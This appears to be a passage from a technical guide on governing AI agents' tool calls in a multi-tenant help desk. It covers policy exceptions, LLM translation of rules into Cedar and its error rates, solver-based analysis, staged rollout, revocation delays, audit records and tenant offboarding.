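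Some requests won't fit the blanks in a policy template and will need exceptions. If each of 200 tenants asks for two exceptions a year and nobody removes any, the help desk will have 1,200 after three years. If each exception expires after 90 days, only about 100 will be in force at a time. Exceptions can also be unsafe in combination, and a tenant with six of them has 15 pairs to check. One might let an agent email the tenant's courier, and another, approved a year later, might let the same agent export customers' names. Each is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send the courier a customer list.

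When several tenants ask for the same exception, the company should add a field to the policy template that each tenant can fill in. An exception that only one tenant wants needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

### From plain language to Cedar

AgentCore can use a language model to translate a plain-language description of a rule into Cedar, then check the result against the schema of available tools. Cedar's analysis then looks for rules that allow or refuse everything and for conditions that can never be true, and the results guide corrections. AWS says this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

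According to AWS, the administrator's description must name any custom login-token fields that the rule should use. If the clinic's administrator leaves out the tenant field, the generated rule might cover every tenant, so the help desk's software should add the tenant condition itself.

Suppose the clinic relaxes its ban on outside email and writes: "Agents must not email anyone outside the clinic, except to send a patient an appointment reminder." A model might produce this, with the names simplified and every field always present:

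```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when   { context.tenant == "clinic" }
unless { context.recipient like "*@clinic.example" ||
         context.workflow == "appointment_reminder" };
```

It looks right, but it lets an agent in the reminder workflow email anybody. The words "a patient" have disappeared. The last condition should have been:

```
(context.workflow == "appointment_reminder" &&
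 context.recipient == context.patient_email)
```

The enforcement point would get the patient's address from the clinic's records. Even the corrected rule can't check whether the message is a reminder, so a fixed template for the text would still be useful.

### How often generated policies are wrong

Current models rarely make syntax errors in Cedar, but they often get the meaning wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, a preprint, gave models 375 written requirements and one attempt at each. Every policy then had to pass a list of checks on what it must allow and what it must refuse:

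| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Cedar | 97.9% | 100% |
| Passed every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Failed checks for excess access | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Failed checks for missing access | 20.3% | 12.4% |

Both models therefore erred more often in the dangerous direction. One example in the preprint resembles the clinic's rule. Finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoices must be approved unless the manager is on the company network. A natural translation puts the network exception in a separate rule but omits the business-hours limit, so a manager on the network can pay an invoice at midnight.

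The one-third success rate is probably a harsh estimate. A policy counts as wrong if it fails a single check, and the full dataset averages 7.65 checks per requirement. A model also helped write the requirements and checks, and the researchers reviewed only a sample, so some failures may reflect a different reading of an ambiguous sentence.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a related preprint from the same group, found a higher success rate with another model and a different test. Working directly from the requirement, GPT-6-Luna matched a reference policy in 132 of 200 cases. The AutoCedar system raised this to 178. It splits the requirements into small statements, has a person or a model approve each one, and calculates from them what the policy must allow and refuse. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's tools return a concrete counterexample whenever the policy breaks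 one of these limits.

In 19 of the remaining cases, the policy met the calculated limits, but the limits were wrong. Three runs didn't finish. Careful checking had moved the errors from the policy to the approved statements, where a tenant's administrator is more likely to spot them.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested LLM-generated policies in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. On 372 statements, a single prompt produced a correct policy 15.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a process that first extracted the parts of each rule. Their test included a style checker, so some failures may have been harmless, but the errors they describe were not. In one, a prohibition became a default refusal with no explicit ban, so another rule could still allow the call. In another, a rule about "the assigned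 nurse" was written to cover any nurse.

The single prompt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, and the longer process got 12.5% wrong. Those figures match five of eight and one of eight, so the sample of prohibitions may have been very small.

A few tests won't reliably catch such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which researchers planted errors in correct policies, and five tests caught only 9.2% of the planted errors. Those policies used another format, so the rate may not apply to Cedar. The preprint's remedy is to have the model fill in a small fixed template and have ordinary software build the policy from it.

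The same approach suits the help desk, where a model could turn "ask me about anything over fifty dollars" into one value in the refund template. For rules that don't fit a template, the product could ask the administrator about specific cases before saving, such as "This rule allows a reminder to a patient's friend. Is that right?" People also need this help with rules they write themselves, since *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes even hand-written policies as hard to verify.

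### What automated analysis can prove

The specific cases can come from Cedar's open-source analysis tools, which AWS announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. The tools turn policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that meets a given description. The solver covers every request that fits the schema, whereas testing covers only a sample.

Cedar's command-line tool can find a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can also find a set of policies that allows everything. In an AWS example, a discount rule accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is every order. The tool can also check whether a policy can ever produce an error. This matters for bans because Cedar skips a ban if evaluating its condition causes an error.

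For routine changes, the most useful check is probably whether the new version allows any call that the old one refused, as Progent does. In an AWS example, a rule allows bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exception to apply only when the order also exceeds 200 items. People could easily misread this edit as stricter because it adds a condition, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's tool labels the new version "More permissive".

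The label "more permissive" isn't enough for the clinic. The administrator wanted to allow some outside email, so both the correct rule and the faulty one should get that label. The company has to ask more specifically whether an agent can email an outside address that doesn't belong to the patient. The solver would find an example for the faulty rule and none for the correct one. But somebody has to think of that question, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that AgentCore checks general properties, not each tenant's own requirements.

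The HKU SPACE article contains a small mistake of this kind. It describes a rule that limits appointment searches to between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., but its sample ban applies only when the hour is less than 9 or greater than 21. A search at 9:59 p.m. is allowed because its hour is 21. The general checks would not reject the rule, because it is valid, sometimes applies and doesn't allow everything.

The analysis also covers only part of the product. According to Cedar's documentation, the analysis assumes that policies are correctly typed and that requests conform to the schema. It can't check whether the orders database has the right price or whether an interceptor (code that adds facts to a call) works. Those need ordinary tests, as do the retailer's daily refund total and the approval screen, which are also outside Cedar.

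### Releasing a new version

The help desk's agents make about 60,000 calls a day (200 tenants, 100 tickets each, three calls per ticket). Before releasing a policy, the company can run a week of logged calls through the old and new versions, with the tools disconnected, and compare the decisions. Replay is good at finding legitimate calls that the new version would block. It often misses calls that the new version would wrongly allow, because agents may never have tried them, so the company uses the solver to find those.

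Replay also needs the facts from the time of each call. A $150 refund that ran when the day's total was $600 would wait for approval if the replay used today's total of $950. Fatmi's preprint shows an email call that waits for approval under one policy and fails under a tighter one. The preprint's sample record stores only a digest of the system's state, a short code calculated from the data. The digest can confirm that a saved copy is unaltered, but nobody can rebuild the state from it, so the company has to save the facts along with the digest.

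Next, the new version can run on live calls without blocking any, which HKU SPACE recommends for AgentCore before enforcement begins. The old version must keep enforcing during the trial, or the agents would have no limits. The trial can't show how an agent responds when the new version refuses a call, because the new version isn't blocking any yet.

Enforcement can then start with a few tenants. If a new version would disrupt 5% of tenants, a random first group of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a group of 50 has a 92% chance. Choosing different kinds of tenants, such as a clinic, a shop and a gym, should reveal problems sooner than choosing at random.

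An emergency ban shouldn't wait for these stages. If attackers are abusing add_credit_note, some work will be lost by blocking it for everyone at once, but waiting could do far more harm. Rolling back to an earlier version also needs care, because it may remove a ban added for an attack still in progress.

### How long a revoked permission lasts

Suppose the retailer withdraws the billing agent's right to issue refunds at 10:00. The authorization server works from a copy of the policies that it refreshes every five minutes, so it could issue a token with the old right until 10:05. If the token lasts 15 minutes and the gateway relies on it alone, the agent can keep issuing refunds until 10:20:

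```
longest delay = age of policy copy + life of token
              = 5 + 15 = 20 minutes
```

The daily total would still limit the refunds, but reading has looser limits. If the retailer had instead revoked the account agent's access to customer search, an attacker making one search a second could copy 1,200 of the 5,000 customer records in those 20 minutes.

The delay depends on what the gateway checks:

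| Design | Longest delay after a policy change |
|---|---|
| 15-minute token, issued from a 5-minute policy copy | 20 minutes |
| 1-minute token, issued from a 5-minute policy copy | 6 minutes |
| Any token, with the gateway checking a 5-minute policy copy on each call | 5 minutes |
| Any token, with the gateway checking the current policy on each call | Until the next call |

The last two designs don't help when a tenant dismisses an employee, unless the gateway also checks whether the login is still valid.

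Checking current information on every call adds little time. Contacting the authentication server took 14 milliseconds in the OGX tests. At that rate, 60,000 calls a day would add a total of 14 minutes of waiting across all 200 tenants. The bigger drawback is that every agent stops when the policy store does. The help desk could use the current policy for refunds, outside email, account closures and customer searches, and a copy up to five minutes old for statistics.

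Policy changes should also apply to work already under way. If Dana approves a $250 refund at 9:59 and the ban takes effect at 10:00, the gateway should check the policy again just before it pays. The same check should happen before a scheduled job runs or a sub-agent uses a token it already holds.

### What an audit record must contain

When a customer disputes a refund months later, the retailer needs to reconstruct the decision. For a $250 refund that Dana approved, the record might be:

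```
time:       7 October 2026, 14:32:08 UTC
tenant:     retailer
user:       the customer on ticket T-2291
agent:      billing agent, release 31
workflow:   refund_request, step 3, job J-8812
call:       issue_refund, order O-5602, $250
facts:      refundable $250, unapproved today $600
policies:   global 12, retailer/refund-request 7,
            agent 4, workflow 9, user 3
decision:   wait, because amount > 200
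approver:   Dana, 14:36:51, with a copy of what she saw
result:     paid, with the provider's reference number
previous:   hash of the record before this one
```

The record lists the version of every layer because any layer could have changed the answer. It lists the user and the approver separately because the customer requested the refund and Dana approved it. The copy of her screen shows whether she had the facts she needed.

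A hash is a short code calculated from a record's contents. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Fatmi's sample record uses this method but has no separate fields for the tenant, user or approver, so the company couldn't answer half of the retailer's questions from it alone. Chaining also doesn't stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the agents and their developers can't change.

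The log needs its own access rules because it contains information about every tenant's customers. The retailer may read only its own records, and no agent should be able to edit or delete any records.

### When a tenant leaves

If the clinic cancels its contract, deleting its policies first would be a mistake. Its main policy object is a ban, and while its agents still run, removing the ban could let them issue refunds or email outside addresses under other rules. A safer order is:

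1. Add a global rule that refuses every call for the clinic.
2. Cancel running jobs, scheduled jobs and requests waiting for approval.
3. Revoke its users' logins, its agents' tokens and any refresh tokens. Delete the stored credentials for its outside services, and ask the clinic to cancel them at those services too.
4. Remove the clinic from other organisations' entitlements, including that of the outside support firm.
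5. Delete its records, tickets, search index, cached results, agent notes and conversation histories.
6. Delete its policies, template values and exceptions.

Backups will keep some of this data until they expire, so the company needs a list of deletions to repeat if it restores a backup. It may have to keep the audit records for legal or contractual reasons, in storage that no agent can read. The global refusal should stay in place, and the clinic's identifier should never be reused for another tenant, because a forgotten token or cache entry could then give that tenant the clinic's data.
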